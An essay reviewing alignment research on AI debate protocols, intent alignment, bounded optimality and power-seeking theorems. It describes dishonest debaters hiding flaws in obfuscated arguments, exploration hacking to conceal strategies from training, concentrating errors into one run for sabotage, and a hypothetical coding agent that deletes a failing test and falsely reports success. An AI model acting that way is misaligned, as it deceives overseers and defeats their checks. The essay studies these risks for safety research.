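In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as getting correct answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. The participants debated physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At first a dishonest debater could dodge questions, or use an ambiguous word and decide later what it meant. The team changed the rules to deal with each trick, for example by adding cross-examination. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither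 side can locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors efficiently. Suppose a dishonest debater insists that it is prime. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither half contains a prime factor. Both debaters can run the quick test, so they know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

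The honest debater has to choose a half to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that half, and after about a thousand rounds only one number is left, which the judge can check by division. An honest debater who chooses blindly each time has less than one chance in 2^1,000 of reaching the factor. Otherwise the debate ends on a true claim, and the dishonest debater appears to have been right.

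Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a careful judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The dishonest debater would choose a sub-claim that was probably true if the answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong, then argue that the sub-claim supported the answer. After many repetitions, the argument contained many plausible claims, and nobody knew which of them were false. Honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the end of a branch to favour the honest side.

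Years before the experiments, Irving and others had pointed out that optimal play might be too hard to compute. The experiments showed that people could often create such situations in ordinary language while appearing to play honestly. Barnes and Christiano had known that real debaters would be limited, but had hoped that an AI's compact internal concepts would guide it to the flaw in an enormous argument. They later decided this was too optimistic.

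More capability does not solve the problem by itself. Debaters strong enough to factor RSA-2048 could obfuscate with a longer number, as long as factoring remains hard. At every finite level of computing power, there may be arguments that both sides can construct but neither can search. As with Nau's game trees, the failure can persist for every player short of the ideal one.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

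Later theory measures how much each debater must compute. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion, the practice of repeatedly splitting a claim and debating one part. The debaters must instead write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. In the software example, the AI that wrote the code would need documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The guarantee applies to debaters with limited computing power, but the method covers fewer questions and loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

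Prover-estimator debate, as described in the July 2026 version of their paper, is still recursive. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into q sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right and loses if she is wrong. In every round but the last, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its sub-claims imply. In the last round, it uses human judgement to measure the error.

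Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and neither player knows which, he can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the likely error shrinks to 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that needs only moderately more computing power than hers and limits how much she can gain by lying, on average over the questions.

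For an honest Alice to win, the argument must also be stable. Suppose each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most p. The argument is stable with constant s if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most s·p. For example, if the claim is that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 do, then at least 15 of those 60 sub-answers must be wrong to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of them, so s = 4. If 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, one error overturns the majority and s = 50. When a conclusion needs all q of its sub-claims to be true, s = q. Many mathematical proofs have this form, and so does the claim that no range contains a factor.

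Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim herself. If either condition fails, the protocol rejects her argument to be safe, even if it is true. So stability determines which questions debate can answer, but Bob's defence against lies does not depend on stability.

The main result for training assumes that both conditions hold for nearly all questions. It then guarantees that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium where neither player could gain more than ε/s^(d+1) by changing strategy. Here d is the number of levels of sub-claims, and in the equilibrium Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. This bounds how much accuracy can degrade short of the limit, which a result about the limit alone does not do, but the tolerance is small. With s = 4 and d = 5, guaranteeing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 requires each player to be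 within about 5 billionths of their best possible reward, where the reward for a single round can be as high as 1. Each condition may fail on at most about 5 questions in a billion.

There is also a gap between proving that Bob has a good strategy and finding it. The proof constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the truth, which takes exponential computing power to obtain. The finished strategy is small enough to run, but nobody can run the procedure that produces it. (An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's later co-authors found and corrected it.)

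*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and states an answer for each. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too unstable. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the sub-claims support the conclusion, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the drug example, he picks one of the 60 studies that Alice says support the claim. If she is lying about the majority, at least 15 of those studies don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false statement without knowing which ones are false.

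If every step has stability constant at most s, one run catches a lie with probability at least s^(−d). With s = 4 and d = 3 levels, this bound is 1 in 64, so 293 runs catch a lie with at least 99% probability. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, a complete check would involve nearly a million claims at the lowest level. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate protects against lies only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does.

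Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. On an argument with stability constant s at each of d levels, any reliable method of this kind needs on the order of s^d human judgements. Theory has therefore only partly solved obfuscation. The protocol handles the factoring trick by rejecting arguments that are too sensitive, but it also rejects honest arguments of the same shape. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Nobody has shown how many important questions fall into either group.

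The history of debate is evidence that analysis in the limit alone can miss serious failures. The 2018 theorem is correct, but debaters with unlimited computing power never face obfuscated arguments, so studying them more closely would not have shown how common the problem is. The unlimited case was therefore a poor basis for confidence, but it was still a useful starting point, much as the relaxation argument would suggest. Theorists found the repairs once they treated the debaters' limits as part of the problem, and the later protocols kept the original game and its tree of arguments.

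### Does training reach the equilibrium?

All these theorems describe what good players would do. The safety case also needs evidence that training produces good players. Buhl and colleagues divide this requirement into three claims: that debaters of realistic size can play near equilibrium, that training has converged, and that the point it converged to is close to a global equilibrium. Developers can check the second by watching whether further training still improves the reward. The third is harder to check, because training can converge without producing optimal play.

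Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that they are never reinforced. A debater might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Its reward would still level off, so training would look complete. One proposed test is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable methods for dealing with exploration hacking a major gap, and UK AISI strongly expects that solving the problem will require new ways of examining a model's internals.

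They also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman, partly to rule out gradient hacking, where a model manipulates how training changes it. The safety case therefore requires a system that is capable enough to play close to equilibrium but too weak to subvert its own training. In Garrabrant's terms, the safety case may fail when the system is scaled either up or down. The theorems don't show that any level of capability meets both requirements.

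In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory for mostly ignoring that debate is a way of training. They model debaters who don't know the judge's standards and must learn them from each round's verdict, without seeing the true answers. In this model, a winning strategy can exist that the debaters cannot learn. In some cases, debaters who oppose each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This is a difficulty for the safety case, which relies on opposition between debaters to produce honesty.

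They also study what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. For every constant d above 1, they construct problems where the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong in k rounds. With d = 10, a hundred bad verdicts can lead to on the order of a thousand mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, the long-run error rate can fall to the rate of bad labels. These are worst cases, and the bad verdicts can come in any pattern. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, but worry about systematic ones. The new result is a reason to worry more about systematic errors, since even rare ones may have large effects.

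### What experiments have tested

*Avoiding Obfuscation* still lists experiments on prover-estimator debate as an open problem in July 2026. Earlier experiments mostly tested simpler debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Buhl and colleagues note exceptions when there were fewer rounds or the debaters knew little more than the judge. They add that most experiments used the same set of reading-comprehension questions and had little recursion, so the results could reveal little about obfuscated arguments.

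Developers have used related ideas in practice. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But mathematics is a favourable case because people can check many of the results independently.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether changing how one side argued could pull the judge towards that side. In each debate, two language models accused different suspects in a detective story with a known solution, and the judge had to name the culprit after six turns. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, is that cognitive biases compromise debate. These debates did not use the recursive protocols, but those protocols also treat human judgement as the final source of truth. If a debater can steer the judge on the last sub-claim, a sound procedure for choosing that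 sub-claim offers little protection.

### What an error rate of ε allows

Even a successful guarantee would leave some errors. UK AISI expects learning theory to deliver a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is small but above zero. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a million actions will contain 100 failures on average. Learning theory usually treats these failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, a capable system chooses where to fail.

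Suppose that 100 of the million actions are critical. If failures are random and independent, the chance that at least one critical action fails is about 1%. If the system chooses when to fail, all 100 failures can fall on the critical actions. The error rate is the same in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them by measuring it.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and argue that the agent cannot commit enough bad actions in one run to succeed at sabotage. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions and sabotage takes ten bad ones. At the same ε, a run contains one error on average. If errors are independent, only about one run in 9 million contains ten or more. But an agent that behaved perfectly for nine runs could make ten errors in the tenth and keep the same average. The safety case relies on resetting the data centre between runs to prevent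 this, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. A bound on the average is much stronger evidence of safety if something also limits the system's ability to concentrate its errors in one run.

### Average loss and early loss

Claim 3 relies on online training, in which developers keep training the system on its own work during deployment. Let ρ be the most value that a single decision can lose, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of order ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then at most of order ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

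A perfect objective is unrealistic, since debate gives wrong answers in a fraction ε′ of cases. Buhl and colleagues give a second bound that adds ρε′T to the total, so the average levels off at ρε′. The table uses ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1 in 10,000, and sets the unknown constant in the bound to 1.

| Decisions T | Bound on total loss, perfect objective | Bound on average loss, perfect objective | Bound on average loss, imperfect objective |
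|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 (the maximum) |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1001 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The bound allows each of the first 10,000 decisions to be as bad as possible, and in general it rules nothing out until T exceeds k². Retraining ten times as often would cut this period to 100 decisions, so developers have some control over it. The total permitted loss keeps growing even as the average falls. Actual losses may be much lower than the bound, but a developer who relies on the guarantee alone must be able to tolerate losses as high as the bound allows.

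This is why the safety case requires a low-stakes setting, where ρk is small compared with everything at risk. If one decision can do large-scale, irreversible damage, a good average over the next million decisions does not make the system safe. Buhl and colleagues do not expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to meet this condition. They hope that earlier systems, working under careful restrictions, can meet it and do useful alignment research before those systems arrive.

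## The case for counting limited agents' failures as lack of competence

The guarantees for debate count every wrong answer as an error, whatever caused it. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, instead defines alignment by what causes an AI's behaviour: an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He used the narrower name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. An intent-aligned AI can still fail, so the definition gives researchers a principled way to attribute some of a weak agent's failures to lack of ability.

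### Trying and succeeding

Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realise that the employer would object to one. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because the assistant was already trying to help.

Suppose the assistant buys apples because it believes the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. In the sense philosophers call *de re*, the assistant is not trying to do what the employer wants, because buying apples is not what the employer wants. Christiano intends the *de dicto* sense, in which the assistant is trying to do "whatever the employer wants" and has guessed wrong about what that is. He treats the decision whether to ask about the fruit in the same way. An aligned assistant weighs how much the answer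 matters against how annoying the question would be, and it may get that wrong too.

He admits that the definition is extremely imprecise. One cannot simply infer an AI's motives from its training objective, just as one cannot infer from evolution that people aim to maximise their reproductive fitness. "What the operator wants" is even harder to define. The definition also may not apply to very weak systems, since an assistant that cannot recognise its employer is neither trying to help nor trying not to.

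A limited agent can have or lack intent alignment today, so saying that an agent is intent-aligned is a different kind of claim from a result about the limit of unlimited computing power.

### Why motivation might come first

In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah read the definition as dividing the work into building an AI that is trying to do what people want and making it competent enough to succeed. He contrasted this with an older division, in which researchers define the right behaviour and then work out how to get it. If their definition is slightly wrong, strong optimisation can lead to a terrible outcome, as with the agent that kept a power grid's outage count low by loosening its safety thresholds.

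Shah expected a well-motivated AI to degrade more smoothly. He thought incompetence would probably cause small problems, and slightly flawed motives might not matter much if the AI still accepted correction, though this depends on what "slightly" means. He also pointed out that people seem able to have the right motivation. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible action for Shah's goals.

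Both men called motivation the urgent part. Shah's reason was that an AI that means well is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He thought it would easily see that it should help people understand their own values and, in the meantime, avoid irreversible, high-impact actions. Its competence could then improve while people could still correct it.

Shah allowed two exceptions. A well-meaning AI might build a successor that is not aligned, a mistake that Christiano's post also lists. Shah was also less optimistic about an AI protecting people from manipulation by other AIs, because that probably takes great competence and the AI can't wait until it has acquired it, though he considered this problem further away. Both exceptions undermine the argument because they are errors that a limited agent makes early and that its later improvement may not undo.

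Wei Dai found the split useful but denied that it separates urgent problems from less urgent ones. An AI already has to know a good deal about what people value to recognise which actions are irreversible and high-impact. Dai also worried that AIs with good motives could give people new powers faster than people's moral thinking could adapt, or sincerely offer them persuasive but wrong philosophical arguments. Shah replied that people could gradually expand what the AI does and deliberate for a long time before approving anything with large effects, but this assumes they have the time and choose to use it.

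Christiano conceded that a definition should not settle priorities. He based his own on rough estimates. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 years at more than 1 in 3, and thought misalignment would then destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value, which works out to about 0.3% per year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about ten times less cost-effective. He called his reasons "entirely quantitative", so someone with different estimates could accept the split between alignment and competence and still work on competence first.

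### Good behaviour with infinite computing power

Christiano wrote the 2018 post after Dai pressed him for a formal definition. Dai wanted to know how badly an AI could misjudge people and still count as trying to do what they want. The test case was an AI that usually infers its user's wishes correctly but misses the user's objection to "mindcrimes", computations that contain suffering minds. Dai suggested calling an AI X% aligned if, in the limit of infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible.

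Christiano saw why someone might assume infinite computing power. If "aligned" meant "leads to good long-term outcomes", alignment research would include the physics needed to avoid a catastrophic high-energy experiment. An AI with infinite computing power could weigh every possible theory of physics, so ignorance of physics would no longer count against it. But he objected that if its competitors did not also have infinite computing power, most of the difficulties that "alignment" is supposed to refer to would disappear as well. He thought the solution to such an unrealistic problem would probably be something like emulating human brains in fine detail and running them very fast, which is quite unlike the promising approaches to alignment.

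Christiano then considered the proposal as a description of an AI's design. It would describe how the AI behaves with infinite computing power, but not how it behaves in the real world. It would therefore leave out errors caused by an imperfect model of humans, which he considered extremely important in practice. He suggested calling this property "asymptotically aligned" and keeping "aligned" for systems as people actually implement them. He tentatively defined an asymptotically aligned system as one that makes the best decisions by the operator's preferences, given infinite computing power and perfect information about the operator. "Preferences" was a placeholder for a concept nobody had yet defined. He thought such a definition might be a step towards one for finite systems, but he didn't see how to take the next step.

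Dai was puzzled that Christiano objected to a definition that ignores errors like mindcrime, since Christiano had seemed to say that this error did not violate alignment. Christiano replied that an AI that fails to see the problem with mindcrime is trying to help but makes a moral error. He argued that an AI that is too weak to kill everyone openly and so plots in secret is misaligned, since it hides the plot because it knows people would object.

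The reply draws the line clearly enough in those two cases, but Dai had a point, because Christiano rejected the limit for hiding errors that matter in practice and then placed many of the same errors outside alignment. In the same discussion he listed some very damaging mistakes that an AI might make on its operator's behalf, such as accepting a risk of extinction that the operator would on reflection find unacceptable. He did not consider any of them alignment problems, since people would face these choices whether or not they built AI. That is a defensible use of the word, but it means that knowing a failure is "only a failure of competence" gives us very little idea of how much damage it does.

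### Well-intentioned catastrophes

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, objected in a review beneath Christiano's post that, under his definition, an agent's "well intentioned" mistakes can be sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user. An incompetent agent that plans very well from a false belief is much more dangerous than one that is clumsy at everything. Shah's expectation of small problems is natural if all incompetent agents are like the clumsy one.

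In her example, Alpha is an AI trying to help its user, and Beta is a hostile superintelligence. Alpha takes seriously the hypothesis that Beta is simulating its world. Under that hypothesis, some irreversible action looks like the way to help the user, but if Alpha takes that action in the real world, Beta gains influence there. Alpha's hypothesis resembles the malign hypotheses that Maxwell raised about Solomonoff induction.

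Shah agreed that such mistakes were possible in theory but said they would be quite surprising, especially if developers were training the AI to be corrigible (open to correction). He argued that if Alpha could predict that the user would forbid the action, taking it anyway would not be corrigible, and it would be hard to call Alpha intent-aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because the user would approve in the simulated world. The user might also be manipulated into approving in the real world.

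Kosoy preferred to prove a bound on how much the user loses by relying on the agent. The proof would require a suitable prior, the set of beliefs from which the agent starts. Under that prior, some actions would be safe in the short term, such as doing nothing and asking the user carefully restricted questions, and the prior would exclude any hypothesis that pushed Alpha to act without consulting the user. Shah pointed out that the same prior would also protect an intent-aligned agent. Kosoy agreed, but took this to mean that the prior alone provides the protection. For example, an agent's model of the world might contain a symbol for "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. If the agent maximises the expected true reward, one can call it intent-aligned and any harm it does an innocent mistake. Yet unless its designers build in assumptions about what the true reward is like,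 it could behave in any way.

This is the most damaging part of the review because it does not depend on a hostile superintelligence. Shah thought intent alignment covered a large share of the likely failures and was easier to achieve than a proof, but he did not claim it was sufficient for safety. He saw no argument that Kosoy's scenario was more likely than an AI pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy replied that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if it is large and takes a long time to solve.

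Shah illustrated his position with 21 tosses of a fair coin, where the task is to say whether heads or tails came up more often. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each toss with probability 1%. Machine B is perfect, but there is only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Machine A gives the right verdict about 97% of the time, compared with about 75% for trying to build B and guessing if it isn't ready. A's advantage depends on its errors being independent. An opponent who could misreport one chosen toss would reverse A's verdict whenever the count was 11 to 10, which happens about a third of the time, and this would make A worse than B overall. Unlike ordinary incompetence, Kosoy's scenario includes such an opponent.

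Dai raised a different difficulty, that motivation and competence may not stay separate. Suppose engineers build a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help, then make it more competent by letting it consult a superintelligent question-answering system. The imitation carelessly asks a question that causes the other system to work against humanity. Shah first called this a failure of competence. When Dai asked about the two systems together, Shah said the split between motivation and competence did not really apply to them, but that if he had to choose, he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano said the combination was not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. If Christiano is right, whether a system is aligned can depend on how careful one of its parts is, and researchers cannot always solve motivation now and leave competence for later.

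### A deleted test

Kosoy also asked where the line falls between being wrong about what the user wants and pursuing something unrelated. A hypothetical case shows what an answer would require. A shop owner asks a coding agent to get the software's tests passing before a release. One test, which checks that the program refuses any refund larger than the original payment, fails because of a bug. The agent deletes the test and reports that all tests pass. Its training had rewarded it for passing tests.

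The agent may have been unable to fix the bug, or it may have misread the request and thought the owner only wanted a clean test report. It may also have understood the request and preferred the score. One run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but further trials can help.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It could not do the task | Lock the test file and allow many attempts | It keeps failing on this bug but fixes easier ones |
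| It misread the request | Tell it that the test is correct and the code needs repair | It repairs the code, even where it has reason to think nobody would notice a deletion |
| It preferred the score | Give the same clear instruction, and vary whether a hidden copy of the test counts towards the score | It repairs the code when the hidden copy counts and deletes the visible test when it does not |

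The last trial is the most informative because it changes only the scoring, leaving the agent's skill and instructions the same. The agent's report is also evidence, since an agent that thought the test was unwanted would have no reason to hide the deletion.

A failure can have more than one explanation. An agent may be unable to fix the bug and also delete the test to raise its score. Its lack of skill explains why the refund check is still broken, but not why it hid the problem, because an equally unskilled agent that wanted to help would have said that it was stuck. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which sorts more than 3,600 records of failed agent runs, includes similar cases. In one, a Claude model reasoned explicitly that a database task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Another category covers models that knowingly submit bad output. A language model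 assigned the labels, and they were highly consistent across repeated runs (κ = 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could still be wrong about motives.

Inability seems to account for a minority of failures in at least one setting. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed episodes from twelve models, on tasks whose instructions left some requirements unstated. In 72 episodes the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required, and 24 ended in a collapse such as malformed commands or resubmission of identical work. In the other four, a repair broke something that had worked. In 21 episodes a check the agent ran showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it in any of its four submissions. These agents had the information they needed, but the audit does not establish whether they failed to understand it or gave it too little weight.

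Even a genuine misreading of what the user wants may persist as agents become more capable. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line and come across both useful hints and instructions that the user never gave. In one example, three leading models all used the hint, but only Claude Opus 4.7 ignored an extra request to save the system's version number, while the other two treated it as part of the job. By Christiano's definition, that looks like a mistake about what the user wants, and so a failure of competence. Yet GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability of the models tested and comparatively low alignment with the user's task, and capability and alignment were only weakly related across the models. A comparison between models can't show how any one of them would change with more training, but it counts against the assumption that general capability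 will fix misreadings.

Repeating the same trial doesn't always show why an agent fails. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error varies between runs, but an agent that deletes the test every time may have a fixed misunderstanding or a fixed preference. One has to correct the agent to tell which. An assistant who bought apples by mistake will buy oranges once the employer explains. But an agent that wants a high score may also comply if it expects deletions to lower its score, so its response is informative only when it believes it could ignore the correction and still score well.

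Behaviour alone is not enough to judge the alignment of very weak or very capable agents. A very weak agent may have no notion of the shop owner's wishes, in which case there is no fact about whether it misread or disregarded them. A very capable agent that would otherwise disregard those wishes may recognise that it is being tested and repair the code in every version of the trial. A helpful agent would also repair the code every time, so researchers would need evidence from the model's internal workings or its training to distinguish the two agents.

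## The case that limited agents need a theory of their own

Christiano's distinction between trying and succeeding does not specify what a limited agent should do with the time and information it has. Economists faced this question before alignment researchers did. They modelled people and firms as perfectly rational, which let them prove theorems about markets. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, objected that real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He proposed studying bounded rationality. His best-known model is satisficing, in which an agent deliberates only until it finds an option that meets a preset standard. Someone who sells a house this way sets a minimum price and takes the first offer that reaches it.

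A defender of idealised theory can accept all this and treat the seller as a rough approximation to someone who weighs every possible offer. The more serious critique is that an agent's limits can change which design is best for it. If so, an agent that copies as much of the ideal procedure as it can may do worse than one built around its limits from the start.

### The best program for a given machine

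In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned this critique into a design standard. The usual standard, perfect rationality, picks the best agent function f, a rule that maps everything the agent has observed to an action:

f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all functions f.

Here V(f, **E**) is the expected utility, by the designer's measure, of using f across a set of environments **E**. The formula does not mention a machine, and usually no machine can compute f_opt in time. A chess program that searches every line of play would choose the right move but might take 10^50 times too long, and a player who runs out of time loses. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over the set L_M of programs that a given machine M can run:

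l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over programs l in L_M.

They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs l_opt. They compare whole programs because working out how best to think about each decision would itself take time.

Their paper includes a toy agent with three decision rules. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and gives an action worth 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. At the deadline the agent takes the best action from the rules it has finished, and an unfinished rule gives nothing. An agent whose computation took no time would always use the slow rule. The table shows the expected value of several programs under a known deadline of 6 seconds, and under a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

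| Program | 6-second deadline | Random deadline | Random deadline, machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rule | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Medium rule | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quick rule | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Quick rule, then medium | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With 6 seconds available, the agent that imitates the ideal gets nothing. Under the random deadline, the medium rule and running the quick rule first tie for best. On a machine twice as fast, no program beats the slow rule. So the ideal is a good guide only if the machine is fast enough, and one has to know both the machine and the deadline to tell whether it is.

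Bounded optimality has a practical drawback because l_opt exists but may be impossible to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they don't yet know which of them plays chess best. They also define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. They build programs that meet this standard whatever the deadline by running solutions for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on in turn. In the toy example, a machine four times as fast is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline. This is still a result in the limit, but the environment's complexity grows rather than the machine's power.

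The standard also takes the designer's utility function as given. If the designer supplies a flawed proxy, l_opt is the program that exploits that proxy best on the given machine. Bounded optimality therefore describes competence under limits, and alignment researchers would need to add an account of where the objective comes from.

Limits on agents' capability can also change how they interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory. If each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate,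 which an analysis of only unlimited players would miss.

### The theorem of the second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general reason to expect such surprises. Their theorem of the second best shows that when an optimum requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting the rest is, in general, no longer the best policy. A textbook example is a monopoly that pollutes. Breaking it up brings prices closer to the competitive ideal, but if nobody taxes the pollution, the extra output may leave people worse off.

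A made-up formula shows how this could apply to an AI. Let k be how accurately the AI understands what people want, from 0 to 1, and let a be how boldly it acts on that understanding. Suppose the value of its actions is

V = 2ak − a².

With perfect understanding (k = 1), the best boldness is a = 1, which gives V = 1. If k is fixed at 0.4, the best boldness is a = 0.4, which gives V = 0.16. An AI with k = 0.4 that copies the ideal agent's boldness gets V = −0.2, which is worse than doing nothing.

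In this formula, an agent that copies the ideal loses (1 − k)². At k = 0.99 the loss is only 0.0001, but below k = 0.5 imitation is worse than inaction. Christiano's expectation that a roughly right understanding is good enough fits agents with k close to 1. Garrabrant's worry about slightly wrong predictions of humans would require a value function that falls much more steeply.

The theorem does not show that idealised designs usually fail. If understanding and boldness contributed to V separately, with no term multiplying them, the ideal boldness would remain best however poor the understanding was. Russell and Subramanian believe that simple idealised designs may be poor starting points for practical ones, but they describe this belief as "unproven". Whether imitating the ideal is safe depends on how the parts of a particular design interact, which has to be worked out case by case.

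### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many researchers expect capable AI systems to resist shutdown and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. It is a test of how much reasoning about ideal agents still applies when an agent is not ideal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, examined it by developing a formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do. They work with finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They define the agent's power in a state s as

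POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s and V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from there. The average E runs over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

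A counting argument connects power to behaviour. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives to reach a cherry, or he survives to reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, and survival leads to the best ending in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. Under certain conditions on the environment, if the set of options one action leads to contains a copy of the options another action leads to, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

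Turner and colleagues' main result about shutdown applies to agents that choose optimally and maximise average reward over an unlimited future. They acknowledged that their theorems cover only optimal policies and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expected the key conclusions to generalise.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that decision-makers need not be optimal to tend to seek power. They replace optimality with a property they call retargetability, which applies to any procedure that takes some setting θ, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a fixed reshuffling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. At least half of the settings with a preference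 then favour B. If n different reshufflings do this without producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The property holds for agents that maximise reward and for Simon's satisficers. It even holds for an agent that picks a final outcome at random and then competently brings it about, because most outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. The property fails for an agent that always does the same thing.

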